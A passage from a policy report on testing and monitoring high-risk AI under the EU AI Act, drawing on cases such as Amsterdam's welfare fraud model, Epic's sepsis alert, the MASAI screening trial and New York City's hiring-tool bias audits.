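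Recruiters can therefore reduce a ranker's bias, pass it on or add their own, and nobody can tell which from the ranker's test results. An employer can find out by comparing the ratio of women to men at the top of the ranking with the ratio among the people its recruiters invited for the same vacancies.

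## Evidence from systems in use

An employer can compare its recruiters' choices with the system's ranking only once both are being made for real vacancies. The CV firm also learns from real use who applies, how badly people scan their documents and whether recruiters read past the first page of names. Laboratory tests can miss such simple things. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020) studied a Google system that had graded stored eye photographs about as well as specialists. In its first six months in Thai clinics, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to judge.

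### What providers and employers must record

Article 72, in the EU AI Act's chapter *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires the CV firm to collect and analyse data on the ranker's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The firm must use this data to check whether the ranker still meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It has to write its monitoring plan before selling the ranker, because the plan is part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. Since the Omnibus, the Commission only has to issue guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027, which leaves the CV firm three months to use it.

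The employers hold most of the information the firm needs, such as whom they interviewed and hired. Article 26 requires them to monitor the ranker and, where relevant, to inform the firm, but it doesn't specify any figures. The firm's contracts should therefore set out which results it will get, how often, and for which groups.

According to the blog post *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), the ranker's automatic logs must cover events that point to risks or modifications, events needed for post-market monitoring, and events that help deployers monitor daily operation. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, which is short for hiring. If an applicant starts work three months after applying and has six months' probation, the log may be deleted before anyone knows whether the ranker ranked her accurately. A firm that wants to compare scores with later performance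 has to keep the logs longer and justify this under data protection law.

Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, they must do so within 15 days of learning of an incident, within ten if someone has died, and within two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. If the CV firm discovered that its ranker was rejecting women and retrained it before reporting the problem, it could break this rule even if it only meant to fix the ranker. Authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures. Under the Commission's draft guidance, if an employer reports an incident to the firm and gets no reply within 24 hours, the duty to report passes to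 the employer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

A breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights can count as a serious incident under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a recruitment system that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. But it would limit reporting to infringements that interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale", a condition that the Act's definition doesn't contain. Without such a filter, authorities might receive more minor cases than they can handle. With it, they may never learn of discrimination at one employer with 200 applicants, even if the same fault exists at 50 other employers. The Commission was supposed to issue this guidance by August 2025 but still hadn't published the final version in the summer of 2026, according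 to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

It is uncertain when Articles 72 and 73 take effect. The EU's Omnibus postponed parts of Chapter III, but these articles are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists them as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. But the postponed parts of Chapter III include the rules that make a system high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check. Until those rules apply, a provider can reasonably argue that it has nothing to monitor under Article 72.

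### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate, and gave journalists the code, documentation and results by group. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed them with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find wrongdoing in a higher share of those it investigated. More than half of its existing investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city also hoped to spare people from debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

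The safeguards were extensive. The developers chose a type of model whose predictions people can follow, and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. The city carried out data protection and human rights assessments, and its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The city also published a page in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, which describes training to prevent excessive trust in the model and a series of staff checks after each flag.

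The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, got the city to use fewer variables but still wanted the experiment to stop. It argued that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results by nationality.

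| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the second, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. However, this can still leave non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. The figures imply that 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones needed no investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

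The city also ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then tested its caseworkers the same way, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

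To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data by nationality, using the general method described earlier. The gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

### The live pilot and the decision to stop

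In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were barely more likely to be right. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the original bias.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A higher cut-off would have prevented the extra flags, but nobody has explained why the bias reversed. Chance may have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of them and 10% of the men. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but the gap would be only 2.2 percentage points, with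 a margin of error of 3.1 points. The city would have needed about twice as many applications to tell such a gap from chance.

According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application alongside the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, nobody knows whether caseworkers would have treated those applicants better or worse.

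Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project's manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. By then the project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The decision was reasonable, because the model found no more errors than caseworkers did and so had little benefit to justify the risk of discrimination. But it sent applicants back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected.

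For privacy reasons, the journalists could not see individual records, so the city ran their tests and returned the totals. The city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets, and some figures for the corrected model differ from those in its bias report. The main findings match the city's internal reports.

### How Smart Check would fare under the Act

Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably be high-risk, although the city could argue that the system was used only to choose whom to investigate. Amsterdam would be both provider and deployer.

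| Duty | What the city did | Would it meet the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Examine data for bias and mitigate it (Article 10(2)) | Compared groups and reweighted by nationality | Largely, though it left other known gaps alone |
| Use sufficiently representative data (Article 10(3)) | Trained on people whom staff had already investigated | Doubtful |
| Achieve appropriate and consistent accuracy (Article 15) | Beat caseworkers in tests but not in the pilot | Hard to defend after the pilot |
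| Provide for human oversight (Article 14) | Had staff check each flag and make the final decision | Probably |
| Monitor the system in use (Article 72) | Measured accuracy and bias on live applications | Yes, and it acted on the results |

Before the pilot, the city could have assembled a convincing file for a conformity assessment, though the training data would have been its weakest part. An auditor could have predicted the excess of flags by comparing the share of "investigation worthy" cases in the training data with the share among ordinary applicants, but probably could not have predicted the new bias.

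The city might not have had to report the result as a serious incident. A statistical gap is not by itself an infringement, and an authority could doubt whether a short pilot with 1,600 applications was large-scale. The public record also shows the limits of documents as evidence. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

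### The childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam was so careful partly because of what the Dutch tax authority had done with childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had used nationality in a discriminatory way. One indicator in its automated risk model was whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. The regulator also found that the tax authority had needlessly kept data on the dual nationality of about 1.4 million people, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021.

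Amnesty International (2023) argues that a discriminatory algorithm helped cause the scandal. The regulator's findings support that view but don't show how much of the harm the model caused. Officials decided the cases and demanded full repayment from parents who had made small mistakes. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 also blamed ministers, parliament itself and the courts.

Anyone with access to the list of inputs could have found this discrimination without advanced statistics, because the list included nationality. A matched-pair test would have measured the effect. But the parents had no access to the list, and each saw only her own case. A provider therefore can't conclude from a lack of complaints that its system doesn't discriminate.

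### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

The design of a field study determines how much it can prove about accuracy. Epic, an American company that makes hospital records software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert level examined, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alerts were correct.

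Epic objected that the study had ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. In 2022 Epic released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

Later work from the same university suggests why the original had looked better in some tests. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found that the model did well when they counted predictions from the whole stay, but its AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act, it did little better than guessing. The model had apparently relied on tests and drugs ordered by doctors who already suspected sepsis. A CV ranker could make the same mistake if its training records included notes that recruiters wrote after deciding to interview someone.

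Wong and colleagues measured how well the alarm predicted sepsis, but not whether patients did better in hospitals that used it. Researchers would need to compare those patients with similar patients treated without the alarm to find that out.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low scores, and two read those with the highest scores, on which the AI had marked suspicious areas. The researchers counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings, known as interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI* (*The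 Lancet*, January 2026).

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm with AI. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI may have made no difference to them. The trial aimed to show that they would not rise by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that goal. In earlier results from the same trial, AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

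The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up will help show how many fall into each group.

This evidence is much stronger than a test on stored mammograms. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in age, health and everything else, apart from chance differences, so the AI is the likely cause of any clear difference in results. The trial also measured what radiologists did with the AI's help, including any tendency to trust it too much. Two years of follow-up revealed many cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had missed, whereas in an archive, how each image is labelled often depends on whether an earlier radiologist noticed something.

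American regulators approved an older generation of mammography software in 1998, and it became widely used. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman and colleagues (2015) found that radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it.

MASAI tested one AI product with the radiologists of one Swedish region, so a hospital elsewhere would still need to check the results locally. The CV firm could run a small trial of the same design, assigning vacancies at random to recruiters with or without the ranker. Interviewers would assess the candidates without knowing which group they came from, and the firm would later compare how well the people hired from each group did in the job.

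### Drift in real use

The pandemic let researchers observe sudden drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found that Epic's model gave 43% more alerts per day in the weeks after the first COVID-19 cases, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its alerts in April 2020. The study did not check whether the alerts were correct, and some of the extra ones may have been, because COVID-19 can lead to sepsis. Such a count is still a useful early warning, since the CV firm can track how many applicants score above the cut-off every day but may wait a year to learn who was suitable.

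Slower drift is easier to study by replaying old records. For *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built models from one year of admissions to American veterans' hospitals and applied them to admissions from the following nine years. The models continued to rank patients about equally well but increasingly overestimated their risk. A CV ranker with the same problem would still put applicants in a sensible order, but a fixed cut-off score would let through more and more unsuitable people. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022) reported some deterioration in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. These tests were also replays. Nobody updated the models or acted on their predictions, so the results don't show how often a well-maintained product gets worse.

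### Feedback loops

Most evidence on feedback loops comes from simulations. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied a published crime-prediction formula to drug offences recorded by the police in Oakland, California. It would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. When they assumed that patrols raised recorded crime by 20% wherever they went, the formula assigned steadily higher probabilities of crime to the same places.

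*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) reports a field experiment in Los Angeles in which officers received maps from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day. The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Two of the researchers had co-founded the company that sells the software. The analysts may also have been sending officers to much the same areas as the algorithm, and a comparison between days can't detect a feedback loop that builds up in police records over years. The trial is therefore good evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts in the short run, but only weak evidence against such a loop.

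If a model's warning leads doctors to treat a patient in time, the patient never develops the condition, and the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023) simulated this with 130,000 intensive-care admissions. After a single retraining on such records, a model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, its ability to recognise patients who were not at risk.

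The clearest real-world evidence comes from a simple formula that Colombia used to give households a poverty score, with some benefits reserved for those below a cut-off. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Camacho and Conover showed that after local officials learned how the score worked, a suspiciously large number of households scored just below the cut-off. People had changed the answers to fit the formula. The CV firm can look for the same behaviour by checking whether scores cluster just above the level that employers use for interviews.

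### The applicants nobody hears about again

An employer never sees how the people it rejected would have done, so it can learn from its records that the ranker chose some bad candidates, but not that it missed good ones. A ranker retrained on those records will repeat its omissions. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) recommends that welfare investigations include randomly chosen cases as well as those the risk profile selects. The profile then no longer learns only from its own selections, and investigators can estimate what it misses.

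In the earlier example, the ranker shortlisted 220 of 1,000 applicants, including 140 suitable people. Suppose employers also interview 100 of the 780 rejected applicants at random and find eight who are suitable. That suggests the ranker missed about 62 suitable people, so its recall is about 69%. But the sample is so small that the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 81%. To get a useful figure, the firm would have to pool random interviews from many employers, and it would need many more interviews to get a figure for each group. Employers may resist paying to interview people the ranker did not shortlist, so the firm should settle who pays before it sells the ranker.

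## Audits, regulatory sandboxes and surveys of companies

Even if the CV firm ran every test in the previous sections, an authority might still not know whether to believe the results. Europe has little experience of using assessors to settle such doubts, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The closest real-world example is New York City, which has enforced a law on bias audits for hiring tools since July 2023.

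### New York City's Local Law 144

An employer that uses an automated hiring tool covered by the law must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, race and combinations of the two, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group. The law does not set a minimum ratio, such as the 0.8 used as a warning level in the United States.

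In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. Most of the employers in the sample had hired Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for employers with less educated staff.

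The low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same product and only one may need an audit, and each employer judges for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said it didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

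Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. A low ratio could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination, which may cost far more than the penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. In the published audits, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Selective publication would explain the difference, but the data aren't enough to prove it.

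In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The responsible city department had relied largely on complaints, but applicants can hardly complain if they don't know that an employer uses an AI hiring tool. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from a consultancy that sells bias audits.

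### What the published audits measured

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The much lower figure from Wright and colleagues is compatible with this, because they counted individual ratios in a smaller sample and each audit contains many ratios.

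In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50% of men, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. If the sex of 50 more applicants is unknown, they could all be rejected women, which would lower the women's rate to 40 out of 150 and the ratio to 0.53. If they were all selected women, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published ratios and found that, under extreme assumptions about the missing applicants, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

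The law requires auditors to compare every group with the most selected one, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. Some audits used artificial test data, and at least one relied on applicant scores from a random-number function, so it didn't test the tool. Employers may also pool their data, so an audit can include few or none of the applicants to the employer that publishes it.

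For tools that produce scores, the law uses the share of each group that scores above the median, which is seldom the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose the CV ranker scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each are above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, made up of 130 men and 70 women, the ratio is 0.54. A European standard should therefore require results at the cut-offs that customers use.

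New York's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The rules don't make clear whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

### Lessons for the EU

The AI Act's Article 6(3) exemption has a similar weakness, because providers judge for themselves whether it applies. But they have to register exempt systems, so EU authorities, unlike New York's, will have a list of companies to check.

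Other problems are less likely to recur in the EU. New York puts the duty on the employer, although the vendor usually holds the model and the training data. The EU puts most duties on the provider. Its authorities can impose much larger fines and can demand documentation and data without waiting for a complaint. But these powers will achieve little if EU officials review the files as superficially as New York's officials did.

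Missing data may be a bigger problem in Europe. American employers routinely ask applicants their race, but European employers seldom ask about ethnic origin. The Act also doesn't require providers to publish their test results. That gives the CV firm less reason to avoid looking for bias, but it would prevent outside researchers from repeating the work of Gerchick and colleagues. They recommend a public archive of audits in a standard format, with old versions preserved, which would suit the EU's database of high-risk systems.

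### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision, usually before selling them. Under Article 57 of the Act, the authority advises participants and gives them an exit report, which they can use as evidence in a conformity assessment. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but remains liable for any damage it causes. Each Member State must have at least one sandbox running, alone or jointly with other states, by 2 August 2027. This deadline is a year later than the original and only four months before the CV firm's own duties begin.

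Sandboxes must be open to any eligible provider, but FARI (2025), a Brussels AI institute, argues that high-risk systems should have priority because one of the main aims of sandboxes is to help companies comply.

Spain launched its sandbox in April 2025 and chose twelve high-risk systems in six fields, including employment, biometrics and healthcare products. The companies went through simulated conformity assessments, according to *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), an announcement by AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency. The assessments covered documents and procedures, such as risk management and data traceability, as well as robustness, error rates and demographic bias. The programme received 44 applications, and eleven systems had completed it when it closed in June 2026, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence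 sandbox* (2026) by Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation.

The simulations could draw on the companies' own data, documents and staff, much better evidence than New York's auditors usually get. But neither the ministry nor AESIA announced which requirements the systems failed, or whether two assessors would have reached the same verdict. The programme therefore shows that companies can complete such an assessment with help, but not that the assessment reliably separates good systems from bad ones. The participants were also volunteers, and firms that can't spare the staff may never apply. Nico de Luis, who runs Shakers, a recruitment start-up that applied, told the technology news site Sifted that financial support would have let the company hire someone to help with the paperwork.

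Spain's next sandboxes may provide more information. A draft Spanish AI law would put AESIA in charge of the mandatory sandbox and require public annual reports, according to Management Solutions' *Draft Organic Law on the Responsible Use and Governance of AI*.

### The Spanish guides

The sandbox's most useful product so far is a set of 16 free guides, which AESIA lists in *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*. They include separate guides on data, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, along with checklists. The guides aren't binding and create no presumption of conformity, but AESIA expects them to be a basis for the Commission's own.

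For robustness, AESIA (2025) recommends that a provider set its requirements and metrics, plan and run experiments, analyse and interpret the results, and repeat the process until the system meets its target. In one example, the provider of a system that detects false reports to the police takes equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words in each, and checks how much the system's output varies. The CV firm could copy this test, but it would have to read the altered CVs, because some changes ought to affect the score. The test would change 20 words in a 400-word CV, and these could include a relevant word such as "nurse".

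The accuracy guide recommends that providers choose metrics that fit the intended purpose and the risks, and compare the system with more than a trivial rule. AESIA also suggests giving each report a code calculated from its text, so that the same report can't appear in both the training and the test data. This catches only exact copies, because an applicant who corrects one comma and applies again gets a new code. To avoid bias from population size, the guide's example collects equal numbers of reports from every part of Spain. That helps to test small regions, but overall accuracy will be misleading unless the provider weights the results by each region's actual share of reports.

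In the data guide, AESIA explains how to choose quality measures for each field, set a required level, run automatic checks and assign someone to review the reports. In an example about staff promotions, every employee must have a starting date, and any leaving date must come after it. The guide would help a firm with no data procedures, but such checks can't detect a prejudiced appraisal.

The cybersecurity guide covers AI-specific measures, which the provider should build into its wider security arrangements. None of these guides sets a general pass mark for the CV firm, because the provider has to choose its own thresholds. The guides also go out of date quickly. The robustness guide, from December 2025, names prEN 18229-2 as the future standard on accuracy and robustness, but that draft now covers transparency. The data guide reproduces Article 10(5), which the EU has since deleted. AESIA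 has promised to update the guides.

### How ready companies are

For its *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 38 interviews with companies, public bodies and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and twelve with experts. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

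None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most looked at data protection, technical problems and business or legal risks, and some also tested for bias. They knew more about discrimination than the companies FRA had interviewed for a 2020 report, but this didn't always lead to better assessments. Many relied heavily on human oversight to catch errors. In employment, nobody mentioned the right to engage in work, although a hiring tool can affect it. Several interviewees expected the Act to help them build better products and to make competition fairer.

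The sample is small, only seven of the interviews concerned employment, and the Act had only just entered into force. Some companies will have improved since. FRA also had trouble finding people willing to talk, and those who agreed may be more confident about their practices than the rest, which would make the true situation worse than the interviews suggest. Interviewees may also describe the procedure in their handbook rather than what staff do. Similarly, nobody checked the answers of the 23 New York employers that declared themselves exempt. A survey would be more convincing if companies had to show a recent test report.

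FRA found that people sometimes disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk. In a 2023 study that FRA cites, the German initiative appliedAI classified over 100 business systems, but for 40% of them it couldn't decide whether they were high-risk. The Act's final text and the Commission's draft guidelines have since settled some of these cases. Authorities could measure the remaining disagreement with little effort by giving the same file to two assessors who don't confer, as the CV firm can do with recruiters and CVs. Without such a test, a provider can't know whether a favourable verdict depends on its product or on who assessed it.

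### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates come from the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. The Commission expected providers to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification.

In the Commission's supporting study, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that compliance would cost €29,277 per system, or 17% of its value. This included €10,733 for accuracy and robustness and €2,763 for training data. They estimated the staff time for each task and assumed the company was doing none of this work already. A company without a quality management system would also have to pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

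The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) to argue that the burden was too high. It put the total cost at €31 billion over five years, and the cost to a small business with one high-risk system at up to €400,000. Renda and two of his co-authors replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that this was misleading. Nearly all of the €400,000 was for a quality management system, which many companies already have, and the requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of all AI applications.

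The reply is convincing about the total, but the cost per system may still be too low for a product like the CV ranker. Measuring recall for one group to within two percentage points requires someone to judge 7,700 applications. If a recruiter who costs €30 an hour spends five minutes on each, the labels alone cost about €19,000, seven times the estimate for training data. Accepting a wider margin of error would save money but give the firm weaker evidence. Costs like these are also largely the same whether a firm has ten customers or a thousand, so they burden small providers most. Invoices from sandbox participants would be better evidence than any of these estimates, which all predate the final Act.

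### The supply of notified bodies

Member States are only gradually designating notified bodies, the outside assessors for biometric systems and many AI medical devices. Buscemi and colleagues give this as one reason companies are unsure how to prove compliance. A notified body has to find staff who understand both machine learning and the product.

The EU has had a shortage of notified bodies before. When stricter rules for medical devices took effect in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies could certify devices under them. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines, to as late as 2028 for some devices, partly because the notified bodies couldn't keep up.

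The AI Act will create less new demand, since most Annex III systems don't need outside assessment. But AI medical devices will go to many of the same notified bodies, which will have to check more requirements for each product. A manufacturer should therefore ask its notified body well before August 2028 whether it will have the authority and the staff to check the AI requirements.
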